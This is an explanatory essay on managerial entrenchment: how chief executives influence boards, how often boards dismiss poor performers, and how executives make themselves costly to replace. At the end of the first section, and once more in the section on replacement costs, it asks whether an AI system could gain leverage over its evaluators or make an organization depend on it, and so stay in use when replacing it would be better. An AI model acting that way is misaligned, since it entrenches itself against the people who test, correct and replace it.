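# Managerial Entrenchment: How Executives Influence the Boards That Evaluate Them, and Whether AI Systems Could Do the Same

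## What is managerial entrenchment, and what is a board supposed to do about it?

Managerial entrenchment occurs when a manager keeps his job or his terms of employment even though the people he serves would be better off replacing him or changing those terms. Economists and lawyers use the term mostly for the chief executives of large publicly traded companies. Such a company may have hundreds of thousands of shareholders, most of whom take no part in running it. The shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires the chief executive, sets his pay and can dismiss him. Entrenchment can arise because directors are unwilling to act against the chief executive, or because shareholders are unable to replace those directors.

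### What boards do

Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, directors manage the company or direct those who do, and the holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove any director, with or without cause. The main exception is a company with a staggered (or classified) board, where shareholders elect only some of the directors each year, usually a third, and can remove a director only for cause unless the company's charter says otherwise.

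*The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's short public guide to its corporate law, states that the board is responsible for hiring and firing executives. Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of loyalty, which bars them from taking unreasonable steps to keep their own seats. They also owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding and to read critically what management gives them. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. A board that keeps a mediocre chief executive after an honest discussion therefore faces little legal risk. The board also does not have to follow shareholders' orders between elections, because corporate law does not treat directors as the shareholders' agents (Adams 2017, *Boards, and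 the Directors Who Sit on Them*).

A chief executive's position depends most on the work of three board committees. The nominating committee proposes candidates for the board, the compensation committee handles executive pay, and the audit committee oversees the accounts and the outside auditor. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires all three to consist of independent directors, according to Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a law firm's chart of the listing rules. An independent director is a board member who is not an employee and has no disqualifying business or family tie to the company. The board itself decides who qualifies. Under the NYSE rule quoted in Weil's *PCAG Chart of Board Requirements* (2023), it "affirmatively determines" that the director has no "material relationship" with the company. Most listed companies also need a majority of independent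 directors on the full board, and NYSE (2021) gives a newly listed company a year to reach it. Companies with a controlling shareholder are exempt from the majority rule.

Only the compensation committee may hire, pay and dismiss consultants who help assess executive pay, according to the Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *NYSE Corporate Governance Requirements Finalized*. This power bears directly on the chief executive's influence. Large companies had set up most of these board committees well before the exchanges required them. Adams cites Klein's count of S&P 500 companies in 1992, in which 99.6 percent had an audit committee and 97.9 percent had a compensation committee, but only 77.1 percent had a nominating committee to find directors.

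*The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) reports a survey from the early 1990s in which 75 percent of directors described their job as setting strategy and overall direction. About 45 percent mentioned overseeing top management, 26 percent mentioned hiring, firing and succession, and 23 percent saw themselves as a watchdog for shareholders. Only about 4 percent of respondents were American, and boards have probably become less passive since, so the figures are a poor guide to American boards today. They do show that directors can put advising the chief executive ahead of judging him.

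### The agency problem

In a 1932 book, the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means listed the largest shareholders in big American corporations and showed that top managers often owned a trivial part of the companies they ran. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) calls the book the first serious scientific study of the field. Berle and Means worried mainly about self-dealing, in which those in control take company money for themselves, and they saw the law as the only real safeguard.

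*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gave the problem its modern form. In an agency relationship, a principal hires an agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to the agent. If both pursue their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The resulting agency costs are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding (guarantees of good conduct), and the residual loss, the harm from decisions that still diverge from the principal's interest.

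Their model begins with a man who owns and manages the whole of his company. A dollar of company money spent on a grander office costs him a dollar. Once he has sold 5 percent of the shares, it costs him 95 cents, so he spends a little more on such things. In general, a manager who keeps a fraction α of the shares bears α of every dollar he spends on his own comfort, and buyers of the other shares foresee the extra spending. Suppose the company is worth $100 million when he owns all of it but would be worth $90 million if he owned 60 percent. Buyers will then pay $36 million for the remaining 40 percent instead of $40 million. He ends up with $36 million in cash and $54 million in shares, so he bears the whole $10 million loss. This gives him a reason to accept monitoring if it costs less than it saves.

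Jensen and Meckling's model leaves out a case that is important to the study of entrenchment, in which a board should dismiss a manager but doesn't. Their manager can overspend, but nobody can dismiss him, because the outside shares carry no votes and Jensen and Meckling leave the right to hire and fire him to a future paper.

The remedy depends on the kind of agency cost. Ma and Shleifer observe that a manager may get only a few cents' worth of pleasure from a dollar wasted on perquisites or needless expansion, so a modest shareholding is enough to deter him. A dollar he diverts to himself is worth a full dollar to him, and stopping that takes the law or very expensive incentives. A manager whom nobody will remove can persist in any of these behaviors. By 1986 Jensen himself had come to think that boards and incentive pay served incumbents more than they disciplined them, and he looked to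 debt and hostile takeovers instead.

Shareholders could monitor the manager themselves, but few have reason to. Suppose an investor with $10,000 of shares in a $10 billion company spends months studying it and campaigning for change. If she raises its value by 1 percent, shareholders as a group gain $100 million, but she gains only $100. She pays for the campaign alone, and her vote will almost certainly not decide the outcome. Selling her shares is much easier. Other small shareholders have the same incentives, so monitoring falls to the directors.

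Replacing the directors is even harder. Bebchuk and Fried (2003), in *Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem*, reported that shareholders typically saw only one slate of candidates, proposed by management, and that rival slates were extremely rare. But a bidder can install a new board by buying enough shares, because the votes come with them. This is why so much of the literature on entrenchment is about takeovers and the defenses against them.

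The picture of scattered owners and a powerful manager fits the United States much better than most other countries. Ma and Shleifer note that in continental Europe, Latin America and Asia, a family or other controlling shareholder usually runs the large company, and that the chief danger is that this owner enriches himself at the expense of minority shareholders. Most of the evidence on entrenchment is therefore American.

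### Entrenchment, long tenure and justified loyalty

Bebchuk and Fried describe entrenchment as one of the ways managers serve themselves, by making it "difficult to oust them when they perform poorly". The definition compares what shareholders get now with what they would get from a different manager, or from the same manager on different terms, so years in office are irrelevant. A chief executive who has served for twenty years is not entrenched if the board has kept him only because it has not found anyone better. One in his second year may already be entrenched if he negotiated a contract so expensive to end that the directors tolerate poor work.

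A board's loyalty to its chief executive also needs careful interpretation, because the reasons for it can be good or bad. Imagine an oil company whose profits collapse along with the price of crude. Its directors keep the chief executive because they have seen him cut costs and believe any successor would have done worse. The board of another oil company keeps its chief executive through the same slump because he brought in most of the directors and they would find it unpleasant to dismiss him. An outsider sees only that both companies had bad results and kept their chief executives. Only the second is a case of entrenchment, and even there the outsider would need to know that a better successor was available and good enough to justify the search and the disruption.

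Adams and colleagues argue that anyone who sees what looks like poor governance should ask why the company chose it, and should give some weight to the possibility that it is the best available answer to a hard problem. A company in trouble, for instance, might have to promise job security to attract any capable manager. But if the manager influenced the company's governance choices, those choices are weak evidence of what serves the shareholders.

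### Two views of executive pay

The sharpest disagreement about executives' influence has been over pay. According to the optimal contracting approach, boards set pay to serve shareholders as well as circumstances allow. On this view, pay is a remedy for the agency problem. Directors look for the cheapest package that will attract a good manager and motivate him to raise the company's value. They may do so because they bargain at arm's length, as strangers would, or because boards that don't serve shareholders face penalties in the markets for capital, executives and corporate control. High pay is therefore not in itself a sign that something is wrong. Researchers in this tradition, as Bebchuk and Fried describe them, have complained mostly that political pressure keeps pay from rewarding success strongly enough.

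The managerial power approach is the view that executives influence the boards that set their pay, and use that influence to get more than an arm's-length bargain would require to hire and motivate them. The excess is called a rent. Bebchuk and Fried, the approach's best-known advocates, start with directors' incentives. In 2001, a board seat at one of the 200 largest American companies paid $152,626 on average and brought prestige and contacts, and the chief executive had a large say in who kept one. They argue that the main limit on executive pay is the "outrage" a package would provoke among outsiders, which also gives managers a motive to disguise what they receive. They accept that market forces shape pay too, and claim only that the departures from an efficient bargain are substantial. The approach predicts that managers with more power will have higher pay or pay that depends less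 on results, and researchers have tested this prediction at length.

### Measuring entrenchment

Nobody can observe how a company would have done under another manager, so researchers rely on indirect measures such as Tobin's Q, which is a company's market value divided by the replacement cost or book value of its assets. A company with a market value of $15 billion and assets with a book value of $10 billion has a Q of 1.5. A low Q may mean that investors expect managers to waste the company's assets, but a company in a declining industry will have a low Q no matter who runs it.

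Turnover-performance sensitivity is how much a chief executive's chance of losing the job rises when the company does badly. If 3 percent of chief executives lose their jobs after a good year and 8 percent after a bad one, the difference of five percentage points is a simple measure of it. Entrenchment should make the difference smaller, but it would also be smaller if the board looked beyond one year's profits to things outsiders cannot see.

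The third measure is the stock-price reaction to an event, such as the adoption of a takeover defense or the sudden death of a chief executive. Researchers take the return on the company's shares over a few days around the news and subtract the return they would expect given how the whole market moved. The difference estimates how investors value the news. It captures only the part of the news that surprised investors, and their valuation may be wrong. They may also be reacting to something else in the announcement. For example, a board's adoption of a defense may suggest to them that it expects a bid.

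All of these measures are subject to endogeneity. Companies choose their governance arrangements, so those with and without a given arrangement differ in other ways too. Adams and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary firms, one of which has, say, a larger board and performs worse. Each firm has its own curve relating board size to performance, and each already has the board size that maximizes its performance. The weaker firm faces harder circumstances, and shrinking its board would make it perform even worse, although a line through the two firms' data points slopes downward and seems to suggest that a smaller board would help.

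There is some evidence that real companies behave this way. In a study of the Great Depression that Adams discusses, larger boards were associated with higher value at complex firms and lower value at simple ones. When the slump came, small firms cut their boards from an average of 10.16 directors to 9.36, while large firms' boards grew slightly, from 14.08 to 14.32. Performance can also affect the board. Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in their survey *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, conclude that boards change with the chief executive's bargaining power, so a compliant board may result from past success.

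The studies of staggered boards and Tobin's Q that Adams reviews show how much the choice of method can matter. In 2009, Bebchuk and colleagues compared companies with one another in a cross-section and found lower values at those with staggered boards. Cremers and colleagues (2016) followed companies over many years and compared each with itself, which removes the effect of anything constant about a company. They found that staggered boards went with higher values instead. Daines and colleagues (2016) used a natural experiment, an outside event that changes an arrangement at some companies and not at others, regardless of what each would have chosen. In 1990, the British firm BTR made a hostile bid for Norton, a Massachusetts manufacturer, and the state legislature responded by imposing staggered boards on every company incorporated in Massachusetts. Daines and colleagues compared 58 Massachusetts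 companies without staggered boards before the law with 116 similar companies elsewhere, from 1984 to 2004. After the law, Q rose at the Massachusetts companies relative to the others.

The last result is not reason enough to discard the others. The cross-sectional result may arise because weak companies adopted staggered boards for fear of a takeover bid. Comparisons over time depend on the few companies that changed their boards, and those companies may have timed the change for reasons that also affected their value. The strength of the Massachusetts study is that its companies had no choice, but they were much smaller than the companies in most of this research, and a young firm with a long research program may benefit from a stable board where a large, mature one does not. Natural experiments also rarely change only one thing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American accounting reform of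 2002, and the listing rules that followed it made boards more independent and rearranged their committees at the same time, so, as Adams warns, researchers cannot easily attribute later changes to independence alone.

An AI system used in an organization also has evaluators, meaning the people or bodies that test it, rate its work or decide whether to keep using it. Could it gain the kind of leverage over them that a chief executive can have over a board, and so stay in use when the organization would do better to replace it?

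## How often do boards remove chief executives who perform badly?

Academic studies usually find that large American companies dismiss 2 to 3 percent of their chief executives a year. The rate would be low if boards protected weak managers, but also if most chief executives were good at the job or if the bad ones left before the board dismissed them. The rate itself is uncertain because companies seldom say that they fired a chief executive.

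### Telling a dismissal from a retirement

When a chief executive leaves, the company must report the departure and its date to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, within four business days, but it does not have to give a reason. *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), a study by the research firm exechange of 2,705 departures from the 3,000 largest listed American companies, found that about 31 percent of announcements between 2017 and 2025 gave no reason. Other announcements are hard to interpret. In August 2024 Starbucks announced that Laxman Narasimhan was "stepping down" after 17 months, during which its shares had fallen by more than 20 percent. A company filing the next day called his departure a termination without cause.

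Most researchers infer dismissals using a procedure Parrino published in 1997. They count a departure as forced if newspapers report that the board pushed the chief executive out. If the executive was under 60, they also count it as forced when the press mentions no illness or new job, or when the company announced the retirement less than six months ahead. Small changes to these rules can change the results a lot. In *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation*, von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid (2023) added a rule that a departure is not forced if the chief executive stays with the company for more than a month afterward. This reclassified 128 departures and lowered the forced share from 23 percent to 16 percent (283 of 1,773).

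The latest counts are higher. The firm exechange classified 39.8 percent of the chief executives who left in 2025 as forced out, compared with a record 41.6 percent in 2024 and 18.7 percent in 2017. It scores each departure on nine warning signs, such as short notice, a missing explanation and a weak share price, and treats a score of eight or more as a dismissal. Because a weak share price adds to the score, these figures can't be used to test whether poor performance leads to dismissal. They are better evidence that the share of departures that are forced has risen over time. Even so, the 134 forced departures in 2024 amount to only about 4.5 percent of the companies in the index.

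Counts of all departures can also make boards look more severe than they are. Nearly one in five S&P 500 companies changed chief executives in the year to late 2025, according to Meridian Compensation Partners (2025), a pay consultancy. Celentano and Mello (2024) give about 10 percent a year as the usual rate for the broader S&P 1500. Both figures include ordinary retirements.

### Taylor's estimate of entrenchment

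Judging whether a dismissal rate of 2 percent is too low requires some idea of what the rate should be. Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, tried to estimate this with a mathematical model of how a board decides whether to fire a chief executive. He measured the actual rate among chief executives in *Forbes* magazine's annual pay lists from 1970 to 2006, using *Wall Street Journal* stories to decide which departures were firings.

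Directors in the model cannot observe a chief executive's ability. They start with a guess and revise it each year using the company's profits relative to its industry and an "additional signal", which stands for everything else they can see, such as how he spends his time or whether the company is gaining market share. They don't know a successor's ability either, so they compare what they expect from the incumbent with what they would expect from an average newcomer, and replace the incumbent if the expected gain is larger than the cost of the change.

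Taylor then used boards' decisions to infer how much they thought a dismissal would cost. If a board's own estimates imply that an average successor would make the company worth $800 million more, and it keeps the chief executive anyway, it is behaving as if replacing him would cost more than $800 million. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, Taylor said that boards behaved as if a dismissal cost about $1.3 billion. Severance, search fees and the disruption of a change at the top accounted for about $300 million of that, and he attributed the remaining $1 billion to entrenchment. Directors may dread the stress of a dismissal or the loss of a friend and business ally, or they may care more about working with someone they find comfortable than about shareholder value. The paper's summary gives a more cautious estimate of the total perceived cost, $200 million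 or more, mostly due to entrenchment.

The model predicts that without the entrenchment cost, boards would dismiss 13 percent of chief executives a year and shareholder value would be 3 percent higher. Normally, only about 10 percent of large companies change chief executives in a year for any reason. Profitability would rise by only 0.5 percent, because bad managers would still do some damage before the board recognized them and companies would pay to replace chief executives more often. Boards already remove the worst performers, so most of the additional dismissals would be of chief executives Taylor called "bad but not horrible".

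The main weakness of the $1 billion estimate is that it is a residual. If boards have a good reason to be patient that the model leaves out, the estimate includes their patience as entrenchment. If Taylor mistook some dismissals for retirements, boards fired more chief executives than his data show, and the cost needed to explain their behavior is smaller. The estimate is also an average across very different companies. In the larger half of the S&P 500, the estimated entrenchment cost was close to zero and even slightly negative, perhaps because directors of well-known companies worry more about their public reputations. It was also lower after 1990 than before. Taylor's results are therefore better evidence of entrenchment at smaller companies in earlier decades than at large companies today.

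### Departures caused by bad results

Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, asked how many departures were "performance-induced", meaning that they would not have happened if the company had done well. The definition applies no matter who made the decision, so they did not have to sort dismissals from retirements. Their main sample covers 2,727 changes of chief executive at American companies between 1993 and 2011. They measured performance by share returns relative to the industry, usually over about three years.

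Some chief executives leave even when results are excellent, because they are old or ill or want to do something else. Jenter and Lewellen's simpler method takes the departure rate in the best-performing tenth of companies as the rate of such unrelated departures everywhere. Any higher rate at worse-performing companies must then be due to performance. If P(x) is the chance of departure at performance level x and P₀ is the chance in the top tenth, the performance-induced rate is

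(P(x) − P₀) / (1 − P₀).

The departure rate was 7.7 percent a year in the top tenth of companies by performance and 18.7 percent in the bottom tenth. The difference is 11 percentage points, but some chief executives would have left that year both because of bad results and for other reasons. Allowing for them gives a performance-induced rate of about 12 percent a year at the worst performers. This rate averaged 4.4 percent across all companies, compared with 11.7 percent for departures of every kind, so by this method bad results caused about 38 percent of departures. The method assumes that bad results cause no departures in the top tenth. A second method drops that assumption and puts the share at 55 percent. Earlier studies had classified between 13 and 21 percent of departures as forced.

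Much of the gap comes from departures that the usual rules classify as voluntary. Their rate was 6.8 percent a year at the very best performers and 13.7 percent at the very worst, which is hard to explain if they were all ordinary retirements. Under these rules, almost no departures at age 60 or over count as dismissals, yet chief executives of that age also left more often when results were bad. The same problem distorts the figures on long-serving chief executives. The forced rate fell from 4.6 percent in the second year of tenure to 1.0 percent after the sixteenth, which economists had taken as a sign that entrenchment grows with time. The performance-induced rate fell only from 7.0 to 5.3 percent. Long-serving chief executives may seem safe from dismissal mostly because they are old enough for their dismissals to be counted as retirements.

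Jenter and Lewellen also tested how boards learn. In the standard model, a chief executive's ability never changes, so each new year of results should affect the board's opinion less than the one before. If the variance in annual results due to luck is four times the variance due to ability, the first year's result should move the board's estimate of ability a fifth of the way toward what that result suggests, but the tenth year's should move it only a fourteenth of the way. Actual boards reacted mainly to the last three or four years and remained about as sensitive to new results for at least the first ten years of a chief executive's tenure. This makes sense if a manager's fit with the company can change, for instance because its market does, in which case a strong record from eight years ago is not much of a reason to keep him.

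These results weaken the claim that boards let poor performers stay indefinitely, but they do not refute it. A performance-induced departure may be a dismissal, a resignation to avoid one, or the decision of a tired executive whose board would not have pressed for a change. Even in the worst-performing tenth of companies, about 81 percent of chief executives kept their jobs in a given year. If a company stayed in that group for three years, its chief executive would have roughly a 46 percent chance of leaving within that time. Whether that is too low depends on how good the available successors were, which these data do not measure.

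### Boards as judges of luck

A board acting on good information should not blame a chief executive for a recession, but boards often seem to do so, according to Jenter and Kanaan's *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*. They examined 1,590 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2001, and separated the performance a company shared with its industry from the rest of its performance. When the shared part fell from its 75th percentile to its 25th, the chance of dismissal rose by about 50 percent. A downturn in the whole market also made dismissal more likely.

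It is less clear that the boards were making a mistake. The published version of *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* reports that the effect falls mostly on chief executives who are doing worse than their peers, many fewer of whom are dismissed in good times than in bad. This could be sensible if falling behind in a boom reveals less about a manager's weaknesses than falling behind in a slump. A downturn may also require skills that the incumbent lacks.

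*Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes a study of S&P 1500 companies from 1993 to 2018. The study compared chief executives whose shareholders had made a tiny gain in the previous year with those whose shareholders had made a tiny loss. Returns of 0.5 percent and −0.5 percent are nearly the same evidence of a manager's ability, yet the chief executives with small gains were 1.9 percentage points less likely to lose their jobs, which cut their risk roughly in half. The comparison applies only to companies with returns close to zero, but for them it is strong evidence that boards, or the investors pressing them, react to whether a return is positive or negative.

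Turnover-performance sensitivity is therefore an ambiguous measure of how well a board does its job, because a board that fires chief executives for bad luck will score highly on it.

*Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman, Khurana and colleagues, 2014) models a company's profit as the sum of the chief executive's quality, the company's own circumstances and luck. Directors can tell these apart, but shareholders may mistake luck for quality. Directors are personally worse off if they fire the chief executive and, separately, if they defy the shareholders. Protecting a chief executive from the board is therefore different from protecting the board from shareholders, although both make dismissal less likely.

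Suppose a chief executive adds $20 million a year more than an average successor would, but bad luck costs the company $50 million. The board can see that he is worth keeping. Shareholders see only the $30 million net loss and want him out, and a board that fears them will dismiss him. If he instead added $20 million a year less than an average successor, a board that depended on him for its seats might keep him no matter what shareholders thought. Protecting the board from shareholders helps the company in the first case and harms it in the second.

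The two accounts lead to different predictions. If insulation mainly protects bad managers, well-insulated boards should fire only the very worst, and the chief executives they keep should perform poorly. If it mainly protects boards from misguided shareholders, the chief executives they fire (before their dismissal) and those they keep should both perform better than their counterparts at other companies. Fisman and colleagues tested this on dismissals at large American companies from 1994 to 2007, using an index of takeover defenses to measure insulation, and the results fit the second account. The performance advantage was largest where the board had many independent directors or the chief executive was new, conditions under which a chief executive would have had the least influence over the directors.

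The evidence is indirect because the researchers could not observe what boards knew or what shareholders wanted. Companies also choose their own defenses, so other differences between companies could explain the results. Fisman and colleagues argue that a board can be too responsive to shareholders when it decides whom to fire, and that having weak shareholders is dangerous mainly when the board also depends on the chief executive. They do not claim that entrenchment is good for companies overall, and they cite a large body of research that finds the opposite.

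### What directors risk by dismissing a chief executive

Directors who remove a failing chief executive lose shareholder votes, according to von Meyerinck and colleagues. The researchers looked at how shareholders voted on these directors at other companies where they also sat on the board, which had nothing to do with the dismissal. They compared 607 re-elections of such directors with 87,799 re-elections of others between 2003 and 2017. After a dismissal, the share of votes withheld from or cast against a director rose by 1.20 percentage points more than it did for others in the same industry and year. The average share was 6.1 percent, so this is an increase of about a fifth. It was about half the increase that followed a bankruptcy at another of a director's companies.

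The difference in votes was almost the same when the researchers compared directors from companies that dismissed their chief executive with directors from companies that were equally likely to do so but did not. This suggests that shareholders were not just punishing the bad performance that led to the dismissal. The directors were not simply distracted by the search for a successor either, because a chief executive's sudden death also forces a search but had no such effect.

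Investors penalized directors only when a dismissal suggested that the board had acted too late, monitored poorly or failed to line up a successor. For example, von Meyerinck and colleagues, in a 2021 draft, quote an analyst who said within hours of J.C. Penney's dismissal of Ron Johnson in April 2013 that the directors should resign as well. The researchers found no type of dismissal that clearly improved a director's reputation.

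Directors who had taken part in a dismissal were also more likely to leave the market for board seats. Those who stayed held fewer seats five years later, and their new seats were at smaller companies. The evidence for these findings is weaker than for the voting results, because some directors may have left by choice and the 2021 draft had found no net loss of seats.

The votes give directors a reason both to hesitate and to plan ahead. A board that arranges a retirement with a successor in place can expect to avoid the penalty, and researchers will probably count the departure as voluntary. About half the directors in the study had joined the board under the chief executive it removed, so these co-opted directors do sometimes take part in dismissals. However, boards with more of them seem less likely to remove a chief executive for bad results.

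Directors also risk retaliation from the chief executive. *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* models a board whose members each have a private and imperfect impression of the chief executive's ability. They discuss their views and vote on whether to keep him, and he can punish anyone who votes against him and loses. A director with doubts may therefore keep quiet until he is confident of a majority. If several directors do this, the chief executive can survive even though most of the board would prefer to replace him.

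### Good reasons for patience

Some boards keep weak chief executives because they expect another change to make things worse. Esade's *Why boards hesitate to replace struggling CEOs after interim leadership* describes Robert Langan's research on chief executives who took over from a temporary one. Boards were much less likely to remove them early for poor performance than to remove successors to permanent chief executives. Directors who owned more of the company's shares were more patient, which would not be expected if they were protecting their own reputations. Investors also tended to react badly when boards removed these chief executives early. That fits Langan's view that the directors were trying to protect the company, although investors may also have taken an early removal as a sign that the company was in worse trouble than they had thought.

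Candidates for the top job also have good reason to want job security. Taylor cites research showing that dismissed chief executives who later run another company end up at one about 90 percent smaller. If boards fired people more readily, fewer capable people might want the job, and those who took it might avoid worthwhile risks. Taylor's model leaves this out, so the 3 percent gain he estimates applies only if everything else stays the same. Shareholders could therefore have been right to accept a lenient board when they hired a manager, even if they later lose by keeping him.

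The low dismissal rate and the departure rates at the worst performers show that boards often tolerate several years of poor results, but not that they do so for the chief executive's benefit. Comparing companies in similar trouble whose directors differ in how much they owe the chief executive would provide better evidence.

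## How can executives make themselves costly to replace?

Even directors who owe a chief executive nothing may keep him because the company would be worth less without him. He may be very good at the job, or he may have spent the company's money in ways that make him hard to replace. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) analyzes the second possibility, focusing on manager-specific investments, which are company investments worth more under the current manager than under any successor.

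The reasoning applies to anyone who wants to keep their job. A secretary can design a filing system that nobody else can follow, and a plant manager can keep starting projects that only he can finish. A chief executive can do this on a much larger scale because he decides what the whole company buys and builds. A company can also come to depend on software, including an AI system.

### How the investment pays the manager

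In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the manager first chooses an investment. The board allows it, either because it knows too little to judge it or because it approves of his general strategy. The two sides negotiate his pay, including perks and the freedom to pursue pet projects, only after the money has been spent. The company cannot get that money back, so the board ignores what the investment cost and compares the profits it expects under him with those it expects under the best available replacement. It can use an industry average to represent the replacement instead of identifying a particular person. The manager can ask for more when the difference in expected profits is larger.

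Suppose project A would make a company worth $100 million under any competent manager, while project B would make it worth $95 million under the incumbent and $80 million under his best rival. Shareholders would prefer A, but the board could then replace the manager at no loss, so he would have no bargaining power. If he picks B, replacing him would cost $15 million, so he can claim a rent of up to that amount before the board would do better to dismiss him. If he takes the full $15 million, shareholders are left with $80 million, which is $20 million less than under A. The other $5 million of that difference is lost because B is the less valuable project even under the incumbent.

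The manager's own shares make B only slightly less attractive to him. If he owns 10 percent of the company, choosing B costs him $500,000 as a shareholder, and he also bears a tenth of any raise he receives. He still comes out ahead if B gets him a raise of more than about $560,000, which is less than 4 percent of the gap.

Once the company has carried out project B, the board is right to keep him, since $95 million is more than $80 million. He is entrenched because his terms include a rent that shareholders would not have had to pay if he had chosen A.

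The same logic determines how much he invests. Let m be the manager's ability, r the rival's lower ability, I the amount invested and p its cost per unit. B(I) is the profit the investment brings per unit of ability, which rises with I but more and more slowly, and B′(I) is the increase from one more unit. Before the manager's pay, the company is worth mB(I) − pI, which is highest when mB′(I) = p. If he owns a fraction α of the shares and his pay rises by k dollars for each dollar added to the gap, he stops investing when

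α[mB′(I) − p] + (1 − α)kB′(I)(m − r) = 0.

The second term is positive because he is better than his rival at running this investment. The first must therefore be negative, which means he keeps investing even when an additional dollar returns less than a dollar.

For example, let B(I) = 2√I and p = 1, with all amounts in millions of dollars. The manager's ability is 10 and the rival's is 9. The manager owns a tenth of the shares, and his pay rises by a third of any increase in the gap. The best investment for shareholders is $100 million, which makes the company worth $100 million. He instead invests $169 million, which raises his pay by $2 million but lowers the company's value by $9 million, to $91 million. This illustrates Shleifer and Vishny's point that managers can do great damage in pursuit of fairly small rents.

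An investment protects the manager only if it is hard to undo. Hiring more workers gives him little protection, because a successor can dismiss them. A specialized plant that the company could sell only at a heavy loss protects him much more.

Shareholders can lose even when the investment is a good one. If project B were worth $102 million under the incumbent and still only $80 million under his rival, it would be the better project. But the incumbent could claim up to $22 million, leaving shareholders with less than they would have had under A. A careful board might therefore reject B. The incumbent would be better off if he could make a binding promise not to exploit his position later, but he has no way to do so.

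### Acquisitions, business lines and personal promises

The model predicts that managers will expand whatever business they know best. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of a railroad with more cash than it can profitably invest. Its chief executive, an expert in railroads, upgrades the line even though shareholders would gain more from higher dividends. The upgrade commits shareholders further to the railroad, which makes them more dependent on his expertise.

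A manager who is doing badly could be replaced by a rival who would run the existing business better, so he will want to move the company into a field where his own skills count for more. If a company loses its technological lead and needs someone to cut costs, a chief executive with a background in marketing has reason to buy a firm with well-known brands. He may overpay with shareholders' money because the purchase also improves his chance of keeping his job. Selling a division, by contrast, should usually benefit shareholders, because he has most reason to sell when someone else can run it better and will pay accordingly.

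Shleifer and Vishny cite several studies that fit these predictions. Companies that announce a merger bid often lose market value, and companies with a low Tobin's Q lose value when they bid. Spending on oil exploration has also reduced shareholders' wealth, and so have acquisitions, especially when managers owned little stock. These findings show that managers sometimes invest badly, but they are weak evidence that managers do so to entrench themselves, since none of them measures how well the purchases suited the manager's particular skills. Managers who enjoy running large companies would produce much the same pattern. Shleifer and Vishny find this alternative implausible, because a chief executive has to work to acquire the power to do as he likes. They admit that it would be extremely hard to disprove, since it amounts to saying that managers like whatever they are seen to do.

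Promises can also protect a manager. The board can see explicit contracts, such as a loan that falls due if management changes, and can treat them as part of the manager's pay. An implicit contract rests on someone's word. When a chief executive tells a valuable engineer that she will be promoted in two years, she may trust him but doubt that his successor would honor the promise. If he leaves, she may leave too. Shleifer and Vishny therefore predict that managers will leave too many of the company's commitments unwritten. Their example is Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive and one of the highest-paid in the United States, left the company.

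Such promises could also explain why a company's share price sometimes jumps when its chief executive dies suddenly, even though the board was right to keep him. After a death, the company probably keeps many of his relationships with employees and customers and no longer has to pay him. If the board had fired him, he could have taken those relationships elsewhere. The jump is therefore evidence that he was expensive, but it does not show that firing him would have helped.

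### Projects that outsiders cannot judge

A manager can also protect himself by choosing projects that others find hard to understand. Stiglitz and Edlin (1992), in *Discouraging Rivals*, argue that rent-seeking managers distort the kind of investment a company makes as well as the amount. They see a manager's pay as the outcome of bargaining among management, the board, rival management teams and would-be buyers of the company. Stiglitz (2004), in *Information and the Change in the Paradigm in Economics, Part 2*, adds that managers can weaken competition from rival teams and buyers by widening the gap between what they know and what outsiders know.

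This can work even against a rival who would manage the company just as well. Suppose she can't tell whether the company's main project is worth $60 million or $140 million. If she offers $100 million, the insiders, who know the true value, will resist hardest when the project is worth $140 million and may give way when it is worth $60 million. She will therefore probably bid low or stay away.

Complexity can also give a chief executive more control over decisions while he is in office. *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius, Melumad and Meng, 2010) models a chief executive who knows more than the board about how much to invest but always wants to invest more than is best for shareholders. The board can make the decision itself and risk getting it wrong, or leave it to him and accept that he will overspend. The more his private knowledge matters, the more willing the board is to leave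 the decision to him.

Suppose an executive wants to invest $60 million more than the best amount, and the directors know only that the best amount lies within a $200 million range. If they choose the midpoint, their typical error is about $58 million (the root mean square, which suits a model where losses grow with the square of the error). This is slightly less than his $60 million error, so they decide for themselves. If he proposes a more complex project with a $220 million range, their typical error rises to about $64 million, and they do better to leave the decision to him. Asking for his advice would not help, because his bias is so large relative to the range that the directors could not believe anything he told them.

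In the model, a chief executive gains from this tactic only if his bias is moderate. If it is small, the board will delegate anyway. If it is very large, no available project is complex enough to persuade the board to delegate, so he picks the simplest one, because an ill-informed board's mistakes hurt him too. Shareholders can sometimes prevent the tactic by first appointing directors who are better at developing their own ideas than at investigating the chief executive, since such a board gains more from making the decision itself. Baldenius and colleagues conclude that rules requiring more monitors on boards, such as those that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, could therefore backfire.

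This result is purely theoretical, with no estimate of how often executives choose complexity for this reason. The model assumes that directors want exactly what shareholders want, and it covers control over investments, not whether the chief executive keeps his job.

### When dependence is worth having

Shareholders are often paying for a manager's specific skills. A company that hires a railroad expert should expect to invest in railroads, and it would be odd to blame him for doing well at something few others can do. Shleifer and Vishny accept that most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably good for shareholders, even though these investments also make him harder to replace.

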